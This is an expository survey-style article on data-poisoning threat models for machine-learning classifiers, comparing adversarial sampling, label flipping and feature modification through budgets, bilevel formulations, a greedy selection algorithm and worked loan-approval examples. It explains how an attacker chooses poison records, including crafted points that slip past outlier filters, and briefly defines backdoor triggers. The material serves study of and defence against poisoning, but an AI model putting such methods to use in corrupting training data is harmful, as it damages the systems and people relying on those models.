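# Adversarial sampling, label flipping and feature modification as data-poisoning threat models

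## What is a poisoning threat model?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. The attacker gets false, mislabelled or unrepresentative records into the training data, and ordinary training on them then damages the model, so the attacker need not alter it directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers attacked spam filters by writing spam messages that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail.

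Attackers differ in what they can do to the training data. They may add records (real ones chosen for their effect or invented ones), change labels, or change a record's features but leave its label alone. This division comes from research on classifiers that must treat social groups alike. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied adversarial sampling (choosing which real records enter training) and adversarial labelling in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. A framework by Van and colleagues, described in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), also covers feature modification.

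A threat model states what such an attacker wants, knows and can do. A claim that some model withstands poisoning means little without one.

### Supervised training

Suppose a bank wants software that approves or refuses loans. It collects past applications and turns each into a record $(x, y)$. The feature vector $x$ is a list of numbers such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. The label $y$ is the loan officer's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A classifier computes a prediction from $x$ using adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly that prediction fits the label. Under the common logistic loss, the loss on a record is about 0.11 if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1.

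Supervised training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training set $D$:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

In practice, the training program starts from arbitrary parameters. It computes the direction in which the loss on a small batch of records falls fastest, moves the parameters a short step in that direction, and repeats.

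Each record has the same weight in this average, regardless of where it came from, but some records influence the parameters more than others. In logistic regression, a record's pull on the parameters is proportional to the model's error on it, so a record whose label has probability 0.1 pulls nine times as hard as one with the same features whose label has probability 0.9. Poisoning exploits this difference, since a few records that the model fits badly can affect the parameters more than many that it fits well.

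### Goal, knowledge, budget and capability

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers by goal, knowledge and capability, and counts the share of the data that an attacker controls as part of capability. Treating that share separately, as a budget, is better because comparing a label flipper with a feature modifier is fair only if both can alter the same number of records.

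Attackers have three main types of goal. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise error over the whole test distribution, so that the bank misjudges applicants in general. A targeted attack aims to change the predictions for chosen inputs, perhaps a single applicant whom the bank ought to refuse, and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a trigger, a pattern the attacker later adds to an input to get the output they want.

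Security researchers often call the first type an availability attack and the other two integrity attacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, since the attacker must also place the trigger in the test input. They also point out that anyone who controls labels can easily carry out a targeted attack by inserting several mislabeled records for the model to learn from. For that reason, most work on targeted poisoning assumes a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned record carries a label that a careful annotator would accept.

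A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about these but may be able to query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Chang and colleagues assume an attacker close to the white-box end, who has the clean set (the uncorrupted training data) and knows the learning task, the model's structure, the training settings and the fairness rule the learner must satisfy. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because it gives the worst case, and a defence that survives the worst case doesn't depend on keeping these details secret.

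Papers use different terms for how much an attacker knows. An attacker who lacks access to the bank's model can train a substitute on similar data, design the poison against the substitute and hope that the effect carries over. Cinà and colleagues classify this as a black-box attack, while Vassilev and colleagues treat it as the usual grey-box method. How to classify knowledge of the defence is also unsettled. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) uses "limited knowledge" for an attacker who knows the data, the features, the model and its training objective but not which defence is in place.

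The poisoning budget is the number of records that the attacker may add or change, and papers report it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Chang and colleagues state it as a ratio $\varepsilon$ to the clean set. If the clean set holds $n$ records, the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$, the learner trains on $(1+\varepsilon)n$, and the poison makes up a share

$$\frac{\varepsilon n}{n + \varepsilon n} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

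of the total. With 1,000 clean applications and a ratio of 10%, the attacker adds 100 records to make 1,100, and the share is 9.1%. A ratio of 20% gives 16.7%, and a ratio of 100% gives half. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report the share directly. On their convention "10% poisoning" of the same 1,000 records means about 111 added records instead of 100.

These conversions apply to additive attacks, which leave the clean set intact. An in-place attack changes existing records, so altering 100 of 1,000 records poisons 10% of the set. This leaves only 900 clean records, whereas an additive attack leaves all 1,000, so the two attacks are not quite comparable even when the poisoned share is the same.

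Researchers disagree about how large a budget is realistic. Cinà and colleagues consider it very demanding, in many applications, to assume that an attacker controls a substantial fraction of the training data, since the data often come from the open web or from many separate contributors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues disagree for industrial settings. Factories tend to buy sensors from a few suppliers, so one vulnerability can expose many devices with almost no extra effort, and an attacker who fears detection may prefer many slightly wrong records to a few absurd ones. Both can be right about their own cases, because the budget depends on who supplies the data.

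The last of the four parts is capability, which is what the attacker may do to each record within the budget. Defining it precisely requires the mathematics of the attack.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Write $D_c$ for the clean set and $D_p$ for the poisoning set, the corrupted records that end up in training. An indiscriminate attacker with an additive budget faces this problem:

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F},\; |D_p| \le \varepsilon n} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[\ell(\hat\theta; X, Y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D_c \cup D_p|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c \cup D_p} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

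The attacker first chooses the poisoning set, and the learner then trains as usual on all the data it has received. The attacker tries to maximise the resulting model's expected loss on new, clean cases, so it must choose the poison by anticipating how it will affect training. Optimisation theorists call this a bilevel problem. Chang and colleagues add a fairness constraint to the learner's part of the problem. In a targeted attack, the attacker's objective is success on chosen inputs rather than loss over the whole distribution. Since no attacker can compute an expectation over all future cases, attack algorithms use a held-out validation set or the clean set itself instead.

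The feasible poisoning set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every record that a given attacker can place in the poisoning set, so it represents the attacker's capability. The learner's half of the problem is the same for every attacker, and the goal and budget can be too.

The damage an attacker can do with one added record depends heavily on which values the attacker may write. Suppose the bank estimates only the average number of late payments per borrower in a year of monthly instalments. It has ten honest records with an average of 5, which is also the true average. Under squared loss, training returns the mean. If the attacker adds one record with value $v$, the estimate moves to $(50+v)/11$, and the expected squared error on new borrowers rises by $((v-5)/11)^2$. An attacker who may write any value can enter 1,000 late payments and shift the estimate by about 90. If the bank's form rejects values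 above 12, the attacker does best by entering 12, which shifts the estimate by 0.64. An attacker who can only submit the files of real borrowers, the worst of whom had nine late payments, can shift it by 0.36.

Enlarging the feasible set cannot weaken the best possible attack, because every poisoning set that was available before is still available. A practical search may well do worse in a larger set because there is more to search, so a measured ranking of attacks need not match the ranking of their feasible sets.

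Notation for this set varies. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues start from an initial batch of poison and define the allowed modifications. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, define the set of complete training sets that the attacker could produce from the original, which suits in-place attacks better. Under this definition, label flips are the special case in which features cannot change, and clean-label edits are the case in which labels cannot change.

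### Why exact solutions are rare

Chang and colleagues call their version of the problem "non-convex and intractable". It is hard partly because, as Cinà and colleagues explain, the learner tries to lower loss while the attacker tries to raise it, on data from the same distribution. Poison also affects the test loss only through the trained parameters, so checking a single candidate poisoning set requires training a model on it.

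Where features are continuous, the attacker can try to improve a poisoned record by small steps. That requires knowing how the test loss would respond if the record shifted slightly. At a smooth minimum of the training loss, implicit differentiation gives the answer:

$$\nabla_{D_p} L_{\text{test}} = -\big(\nabla_{D_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}$$

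The first factor describes how a change in the poison changes the slope of the training loss, and the last is the sensitivity of test loss to the parameters. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which has one row and one column per parameter. Inverting it is easy for a linear model with ten features, but for a network with a million parameters the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries. Even a perfect gradient leads only to a local optimum, and training a deep network seldom ends at an exact minimum. Chang and colleagues note that when the training loss is convex and the learner has no fairness constraint, attackers can replace the learner's half of the problem with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero, which makes approximate solutions possible.

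An attacker cannot partly flip a label, so label flipping requires searching over combinations of records. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 records out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose 6.

Sosnin and colleagues encoded the choice of poison, every training step and the final test predictions as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both continuous and whole-number variables. Solvers can prove that a solution to such a problem is the best possible. The model was a single linear layer, and the random starting point and the order of the data were fixed. On a synthetic set of 100 training points, with an hour per run, the solver proved which label flips were worst only for budgets of up to five flips. For larger budgets, it still returned a valid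 limit on the damage, but not the exact worst case.

Most results on poisoning bound the possible damage from one side. A working attack gives a lower bound, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a stronger one. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that a prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated budget and threat model. The gap between the two bounds can be wide.

### How taxonomies sort capabilities

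The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, control of source code, query access, and the "label limit". The label limit is actually a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot set the labels of the poisoned records. Control of training data covers both inserting and modifying records, so the taxonomy does not separate additive attacks from in-place ones. Label flippers and feature modifiers both control training data, but only feature modifiers are subject to the label limit.

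Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker manipulates. Label attacks change only labels, input attacks change only features, and data attacks change both or fabricate whole records. Another survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), uses a coarser division into dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, and also classifies attacks by goal, knowledge and training method.

Adversarial sampling fits these schemes badly. An insider at the bank might only choose which genuine applications reach the training set. This doesn't change any labels or features or fabricate any records, so none of the three categories used by Zhao and colleagues describes the attack. In the NIST scheme, the insider has control of training data under the label limit, but so does someone who rewrites the income field on every form.

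## How do the three feasible sets differ?

Chang and colleagues give their attacker an attack pool $D_k$ of $m$ real records from the same distribution as the clean set. An attacker who could write any record would be stronger, but they regard that as less realistic. Their example is an insider who can leave out genuine loan applications but cannot fake them. A more influential insider might also sway some of the loan decisions, which later serve as labels.

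These two employees have different feasible poisoning sets. For adversarial sampling, the set is the pool itself. Label flipping adds a copy of every pool record with the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{sample}} = D_k, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{flip}} = D_k \cup \{(x, 1-y) : (x,y) \in D_k\}$$

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, kept both attackers and added one who leaves a record's label alone but replaces $x$ with a modified vector $x'$. Their definition does not limit how far $x'$ may lie from $x$. A limit appears only in their experiments, where they flip one randomly chosen binary feature in each record. Some limit is necessary, because otherwise the attacker could turn any record into any other with the same label. If $d$ measures the distance between two feature vectors and $r$ is the largest change allowed, the set is

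$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{feature}} = \{(x', y) : (x,y) \in D_k,\; d(x, x') \le r\}$$

The distance might be the number of features that differ or the largest change in any one feature. A change of zero is allowed, so this set also contains the pool.

The two papers differ in details that affect what the attacker can do. Chang and colleagues let the attacker flip any label in the pool, whereas Van and colleagues flip a fraction of the labels (15%, at random, in their experiments) before the attacker chooses. Van and colleagues' wording suggests that each flipped record replaces its original. If so, their flipping set is no larger than the pool and lacks the originals of the flipped records, which a sampling attacker can still use. They also remove a record from the feasible set once the attacker has used it, while Chang and colleagues' algorithm can pick the same record repeatedly. Van and colleagues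 define the pool as a sample from the clean distribution, but in their tests on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, about four-fifths of the pool consists of records that a trained classifier fits badly. The sampling attacker in those tests therefore has far more unusual records to choose from than the definition implies.

### Other names for the same attacks

Label flipping is much older than this three-way division. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, traces it to 2011 work by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. With more than two classes, the attacker must also choose the new label, so the flipping set can include a copy of each record for every class. In regression, the label is a number and has no opposite. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore use the term label manipulation,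 and they consider it alongside feature manipulation and an attack that combines the two.

Most researchers do not treat sampling as a separate attack. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned data, still divides attacks into label flipping and clean-label attacks, using the latter term for perturbed features. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) mentions the closest match to sampling, a "clean attack" that only adds true images with their true labels. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) divides bias into missing data, flipped labels and fake data. The missing-data category is related to sampling and covers cases such as a survey that skips low-income neighbourhoods. An insider who withholds applications causes the same kind of gap on purpose.

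*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) uses the word "sampling" more loosely. It describes a "dynamic proportional sampling strategy" for making a classifier unfair to a social group. The algorithm selects training records for which a substitute model does not yet predict the outcome from group membership alone, then adds copies of them with the label set to match the group. If no such records exist, it draws each feature value at random. In the terms of Chang and colleagues, the added records may include real records (where the label already matched), flipped records and crafted points, which are records whose features and labels the attacker invents within stated limits. An attacker limited to adversarial sampling could add only the real records.

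"Feature" is ambiguous too, since it can mean the numbers that a network computes from an image. Zhao and colleagues describe feature space attacks, in which the attacker edits a poisoned image so that these numbers resemble those of a chosen target. This is still feature modification as defined above, because the attacker edits the image itself and the limit $r$ applies to its pixels.

### Counting the sets

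A small example shows how the sets overlap. Suppose each record has four binary features and the pool holds three records: $(0000, 0)$, $(1110, 0)$ and $(0011, 1)$. The feature modifier may change one bit.

The sampling attacker can use only these 3 records. The label flipper can also use $(0000, 1)$, $(1110, 1)$ and $(0011, 0)$, which makes 6. The feature modifier can leave each record alone or change any one of its four bits, which gives 5 possibilities per record. The resulting 15 records are all distinct, because the two records with label 0 differ in three bits and the third record has a different label. An attacker who may craft anything can use any of the $2^4 = 16$ feature vectors with either label, which makes 32 records.

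If the budget is two different records, there are 3 possible poisoning sets for sampling, 15 for label flipping, 105 for feature modification and 496 for crafting. Allowing the attacker to use the same record twice raises these counts to 6, 21, 120 and 528.

Both the flipping set and the feature set contain the pool, so with the same budget each attacker's best attack is at least as strong as the best sampling attack. But neither set contains the other. Only the flipper can submit $(0000, 1)$, since the one pool record with label 1 is two bits away from 0000. Only the feature modifier can submit $(1000, 0)$. The feature set is two and a half times as large as the flipping set, but that doesn't mean the feature modifier can do more harm, because the flipper might need just one record that the feature modifier cannot make.

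The relation between the sets depends on how many bits may change. With two bits, the feature-modification set grows to 27 records and includes five of the six records in the label-flipping set, all but $(1110, 1)$. With three bits, it has 31 records and contains the whole label-flipping set. With four bits, it contains all 32 records, the same set as crafting. The two sets match only because the pool contains both labels. If the pool held only approved applications, changing features could not produce a refused one.

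In larger problems, the sets differ much more in size. With a pool of 1,000 records and 20 binary features, a sampling attacker has 1,000 choices and a label flipper has at most 2,000. A feature modifier who may change one bit has up to 21,000, and an attacker who may craft any record has about 2.1 million.

### Adding records or altering them

Chang et al. and Van et al. treat all of these attacks as additive. A "flipped" or "modified" record is a pool record that the attacker changes before submitting it. Other papers also describe additive attacks, under various names. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), label flipping means taking extra records from the group under attack, giving them a wrong label and adding them to the training set. *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes "semi-optimal" attacks, in which the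 attacker optimises the features of the added points but keeps their original labels. This suits an attacker who has no control over labelling. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), the attacker may add any valid input with any label.

Much other work uses the same words for in-place attacks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which proposes a defence with provable guarantees, defines label flipping as changing only the labels of a given number of existing training records. In the in-place definition by Sosnin and colleagues, the attacker may alter a limited number of training records, each within a feature limit $\epsilon$ and a label limit $\nu$:

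$$\|x - \tilde{x}\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \|y - \tilde{y}\|_q \le \nu$$

The first condition means that no single feature moves by more than $\epsilon$. In regression, $\nu$ limits how far the label can move, and in classification it determines whether the label can change at all. A stronger attacker can replace records with unrelated ones. The limit on a new record then depends only on the range of values that an input may take, not on the record it replaces.

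*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines five attackers with a budget $b$. One replaces up to $b$ records, one flips up to $b$ labels, one adds up to $b$ records, one removes up to $b$ records, and one may both remove $b$ and add $b$. The attacker who replaces records is a targeted version of an older noise model from learning theory. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lists six attackers who insert, delete or modify records. It has no separate entry for inserting and deleting together because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding one.

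This equivalence affects how flips count toward a budget. An in-place flip removes $(x, y)$ and adds $(x, 1-y)$. If the attacker has separate allowances for removals and additions, as in the definition by Gao and colleagues, $b$ flips fit within a budget of $b$. If one total covers both, the same flips use $2b$.

The feasible sets also differ in whether attackers can reorder the records. Gao and colleagues let attackers rearrange the training set after changing it, while Sosnin and colleagues keep every altered record in its original position. Order can matter for a neural network, which learns from one small batch after another, but it has no effect on a model that depends only on averages.

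*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) ranks attackers' capabilities from weak to strong as reading data, injecting it, modifying it and corrupting it logically. In-place attacks therefore rank above additive ones, which is plausible because an attacker who modifies data can destroy good evidence as well as supply bad evidence. Whether the ranking holds depends on what the attacker is allowed to write.

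### A classifier with one feature

Suppose the bank reduces each application to a single risk score. Class A contains the applications its loan officers approved, with scores from −2 to 2 and a mean of 0. Class B contains those they refused, with scores from 2 to 6 and a mean of 4. The clean set has 100 records of each class. In both the clean set and the attack pool, at least ten records of each class lie at each end of that class's range.

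The bank's classifier sets its boundary at the midpoint between the two class means, approving applicants below it and refusing those above. On clean data the boundary is at $(0+4)/2 = 2$. The attacker can add or alter ten records and wants to raise the boundary so that the bank approves applicants it should refuse.

If an additive attacker adds ten records with score $v$ and label A, the mean of A becomes $10v/110$ and the boundary rises by half of that, or $v/22$. For a sampling attacker, these must be real A records, whose highest score is 2, so the boundary moves to 2.09. Adding five A records at 2 and five B records at 6 does slightly better, at 2.095. A feature modifier who may shift scores by 0.5 can raise the A records from 2 to 2.5 and reach 2.11. An attacker who can craft points anywhere on the scale from −2 to 6 can add ten at 6 with label A and reach 2.27.

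Additive label flipping also reaches 2.27, without changing any scores. The pool contains real B records with a score of 6, and once the attacker relabels them as A, they are identical to the best crafted points.

For in-place attacks the calculation is different, because every change also takes something away. If the attacker relabels the ten lowest B records as A, class A gains ten records at 2 and class B loses them. The new boundary is

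$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{110} + \frac{380}{90}\right) \approx 2.20$$

Relabelling the ten highest B records would raise the mean of A more, but it would also remove the highest scores from B. The boundary would then reach only 2.16.

Shifting ten existing scores upwards by $s$ raises their class mean by $10s/100$ and the boundary by half that, $s/20$. A shift of 0.5 therefore moves the boundary to 2.025. If scores may move anywhere between −2 and 6, the attacker can move ten A records from −2 to 6, a shift of 8, which moves the boundary to 2.40.

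| What the attacker may do with ten records | Boundary, records added | Boundary, records altered in place |
|---|---|---|
| Choose real A records | 2.09 | not applicable |
| Shift scores by up to 0.5 | 2.11 | 2.025 |
| Flip labels | 2.27 | 2.20 |
| Keep label A, set any score from −2 to 6 | 2.27 | 2.40 |

Whether label flipping or feature modification does more damage depends on the limits. When the attacker alters existing records, flipping does more damage until the allowed feature shift reaches about 4, the distance between the two class means. When the attacker adds records instead, the two do equal damage at a shift of exactly 4, when an A record can move from 2 to 6. The ranking by Xiong and colleagues also holds only in part. Altering records is stronger than adding them if scores may take any value, but weaker for label flips and for small shifts.

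A limit on the number of records can matter as much as a limit on the size of each change. Feature attacks on images often alter a large part of the training set very slightly. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes one attack that puts a small sticker on every image. If the attacker in the bank example could raise all 200 scores by 0.5, the boundary would move to 2.50, further than with any of the ten-record attacks. The in-place shift is the weakest attack in the table because the budget there limits the number of records. A limit on the size of the changes would favour it.

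None of the attackers in the table can withhold records from the clean set. Chang and colleagues gave withholding as part of their reason for studying sampling, but their formal attacker only chooses what to add. An insider who deleted the ten A records with a score of −2 would raise the mean of A to 0.22 and the boundary to 2.11, a little further than adding ten real records would move it.

A defender can also shrink the feasible set. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses the term "feasible set" for the records that survive the defender's filter. One of its filters discards any record too far from the mean of its class. Suppose the bank discards records more than 2.5 from their class mean, so that an A record at 6 no longer survives. The bank computes the class means from data that already include the poison, so ten crafted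 records at 2.75 raise the mean of A to 0.25 and lie exactly at the limit. The boundary then moves to about 2.125 instead of 2.27. Sampling still reaches 2.09, since all the records are real A records within the usual range. In-place flips of B records at 2 also survive and still reach 2.20, so they now do more damage than crafted additions.

These figures are specific to a classifier that uses only class means, where a record's influence grows steadily with its distance from the rest of its class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each applicant the label of the closest training record. Ten A records at 6 would cause errors only for applicants with scores near 6, however far those records were from the rest of class A.

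### The population view

Statisticians often describe corruption by its effect on the whole distribution of the data. Let $P$ be the clean distribution of features and labels together. In an additive attack, the learner trains on a mixture of $P$ and the distribution $Q$ of the poison:

$$P' = (1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

Here $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the training set, about 4.8% when the attacker adds ten records to 200. The feasible set determines which distributions $Q$ can be. If the attacker may craft anything, $Q$ can be any distribution on valid records. In sampling, the attacker can only change how common each kind of record in the pool is. An attacker who picks $k$ different records from a pool of $m$ can make a kind at most $m/k$ times as common in the poison as it is in the pool. With ten picks from a pool of 200, the factor is 20, so a kind that makes up 5% of the pool can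 fill the entire poisoning set, while one that makes up 1% can fill at most a fifth of it. If the attacker may reuse records, one record of a kind is enough to fill the set.

An additive label flipper has the same restriction on features but may attach either label. An additive feature modifier selects records from the pool and can then move each one by up to $r$.

For every additive attack, the total variation distance between $P$ and $P'$ is at most $\alpha$. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) says that robust statistics has traditionally focused on this kind of corruption, in which a small part of the data may be arbitrarily wrong.

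In-place label flipping changes the relation between features and labels but not the distribution of the features. In the bank example, the 200 scores are the same before and after the attack, so a defender who looks only at scores will not detect it. The label counts change to 110 approvals and 90 refusals. In-place feature modification instead changes the scores and leaves 100 records in each class.

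Total variation is a poor measure of feature modification. If the attacker moves every score by a tiny amount, it can be as high as 1, its maximum, because no record need keep its old value. A transport distance is more suitable, since it measures how far records must move to turn one distribution into the other. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, define the cost of changing a record $(x, y)$ into $(x', y')$ as

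$$c = d(x, x') + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}$$

The second term is zero if the label stays the same and infinite if it changes. They then limit the attacker by the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the longest move any record has to make under the best matching of the two distributions. If no feature vector moves by more than $\epsilon$ and no label changes, the poisoned distribution lies within distance $\epsilon$ of the clean one, regardless of how many records the attacker changed, but a single flipped label makes that distance infinite.

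Zhu and colleagues measure corruption, such as systematic measurement error, with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is based on the average move instead of the longest. In the bank example, when an attacker raises scores in place, the boundary shifts by exactly the average move. Raising ten of the 200 scores by 0.5 gives an average move of 0.025, raising ten by 8 gives 0.40, and raising all 200 by 0.5 gives 0.50. The longest move is 0.5 in both the first and last attacks, although the last shifts the boundary twenty times as far.

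All these descriptions treat the training set as an unordered sample from a distribution. Tao and colleagues point out that this fits a learner that shuffles the data before training. If the learner takes records in the order they arrive, an attacker may also be able to exploit that order, which Tao and colleagues' distance does not measure.

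## What can an attacker do by adding points?

An attacker choosing up to 100 records to add from a pool of 1,000 real loan applications cannot train a model on every possible poisoning set, so attack programs build the set one record at a time. For adversarial sampling, Chang and colleagues use a running model as a stand-in for the one the bank will train. At each step, the program picks the record that the running model fits worst.

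### The online selection algorithm

The program starts from some initial parameters $\theta^0$ and repeats three steps until it has selected $\varepsilon n$ records.

1. It computes the loss of every record in the feasible set at the current parameters and selects the worst one:
$$(x^t, y^t) = \arg\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta^{t-1}; x, y)$$
2. It adds that record to the poisoning set.
3. It takes one gradient step of size $\eta$, which lowers the loss on the clean set and the selected record together:
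$$\theta^t = \theta^{t-1} - \eta\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\nabla\ell(\theta^{t-1};x,y) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(\theta^{t-1};x^t,y^t)\Big)$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ weights the selected record as if the whole budget consisted of copies of it. In the third step, the running model adapts to the poison, as the bank's model will later. Without that step, the program would select the same record every time.

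Chang and colleagues also include a fairness penalty in the first and third steps. Without it, the procedure closely resembles one that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang devised for crafted points in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017).

In a pool of real applications, the records with the highest loss are oddities, such as an applicant with excellent finances whom a tired loan officer refused. Finding them takes little computation. With 1,000 records in the pool and a budget of 100, the program evaluates 100,000 losses, takes 100 gradient steps, and never trains a model to completion.

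### What the regret bound guarantees

Although the procedure looks only one step ahead, it comes close to the best possible attack on a surrogate objective. The surrogate is the lowest loss that any parameters can achieve on the clean and poisoned records together:

$$M(D_p) = \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The attacker wants a high loss on new cases. The surrogate replaces that loss with the loss on the clean training set, then adds the loss on the poisoned points. Since losses are never negative, the addition cannot lower the total, so the surrogate is an approximate upper bound on the damage. $M^*$ is its highest value over all poisoning sets within the budget.

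The proof uses an idea from online learning, in which a learner must choose its parameters before it sees each round's loss. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. Here, the running model is the learner, there are $T = \varepsilon n$ rounds, and the loss in round $t$ is

$$f_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y) + \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta;x^t,y^t)$$

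Averaged over all rounds, $f_t$ is exactly the combined loss in the surrogate, so the best fixed parameters have an average loss of $M(D_p)$. The running model's average loss is at least $M^*$. In every round it faces the worst record for its current parameters, and no poisoning set could give those parameters a higher combined loss. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$M^* - M(D_p) \le \frac{\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n}$$

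For convex losses and suitable step sizes, the regret of gradient methods grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds. The upper bound on the gap therefore halves when the budget quadruples. The proof also assumes that the attacker can reuse records. If the program removes each record from the pool after selecting it, as Van and colleagues' program does, the worst record may be missing in later rounds and the proof no longer holds.

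A high combined loss does not always mean much damage. The bank in the earlier example estimates the average number of late payments from ten records with a mean of 5. Suppose the attacker may add two records from a pool of borrowers who had between one and nine late payments. At an estimate of 5, the records at 1 and 9 tie for the highest loss. If the program picks the 9, the running estimate rises, so the 1 then has the highest loss and the program picks it next. The two records cancel out, and the bank's estimate stays at 5. Two records at 9 would have raised it to 5.67.

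The useless pair was the better choice by the surrogate's measure, because it adds 32 to the total squared error, while two nines add only 26.7. It scores higher because the model cannot fit both of its records at once, so most of the added loss comes from the poison points themselves.

### Crafted points inside an outlier filter

An attacker who invents records can choose far more extreme ones, so the damage depends on which records the defender accepts. Steinhardt and colleagues studied defenders who discard outliers before training, so the attacker's feasible set is the points that pass the filter.

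They used two filters, both based on the centroid $\mu_y$ of each class, which is the mean of its feature vectors:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{sphere}} = \{(x,y): \|x-\mu_y\|_2 \le r_y\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{slab}} = \{(x,y): |\langle x-\mu_y,\; \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y\}$$

The sphere filter discards any record further than $r_y$ from the centroid of its own class. The slab filter uses only the distance from that centroid along the line through the two centroids, and discards records for which this distance is too large. Suppose approved applications have their centroid at (0, 0) and refused ones at (4, 0). The sphere has radius 3, and the slab allows a distance of 2 along the line. An invented approval at (0, 10) passes the slab filter, because its distance along the line is 0, but fails the sphere filter. One at (2.5, 0) passes the sphere filter but fails the slab filter, so a defender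 who uses both filters discards both records.

When the attacker can craft points, the feasible set contains infinitely many records, so the program can no longer score each one. For a support vector machine, it can instead find the record with the highest loss directly. The machine uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\langle\theta,x\rangle)$ with labels of +1 and −1, so this record is the one that makes $y\langle\theta,x\rangle$ as small as the filters allow. Finding it is a standard convex problem, which the program solves once for each label.

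A single run gives both an attack and an upper bound on the loss that any attack can cause. The selected points are the attack, and the loss they cause is a lower bound on $M^*$. Each round also gives an upper bound on $M^*$, which is the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss of the worst feasible record, both measured at the current parameters. This bound holds for any parameters, so the program keeps the lowest one it finds. The regret bound ensures that the upper and lower bounds are close.

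The result is an approximate certificate. It requires a convex loss, a clean training loss close to the test loss, and a filter that doesn't remove much important clean data. It also has to be computed on clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for testing a defence during design rather than as a guarantee for a deployed model.

### Filters with true and poisoned centroids

In their first experiments, Steinhardt and colleagues gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by basing the filters on the true centroids, which the poison could not affect. They tested MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean set, no attack they tried raised test error above 4% on either dataset. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10%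 for Dogfish.

The result was very different for IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Adding 750 poisoned reviews, or 3%, raised test error from 12% to 23%, although the defender still knew the true centroids. The features were counts of 89,527 words, and the attacker's problem was harder because the counts had to be whole numbers. The program solved it with fractional counts and then rounded them at random, so the attack was probably weaker than the best possible one.

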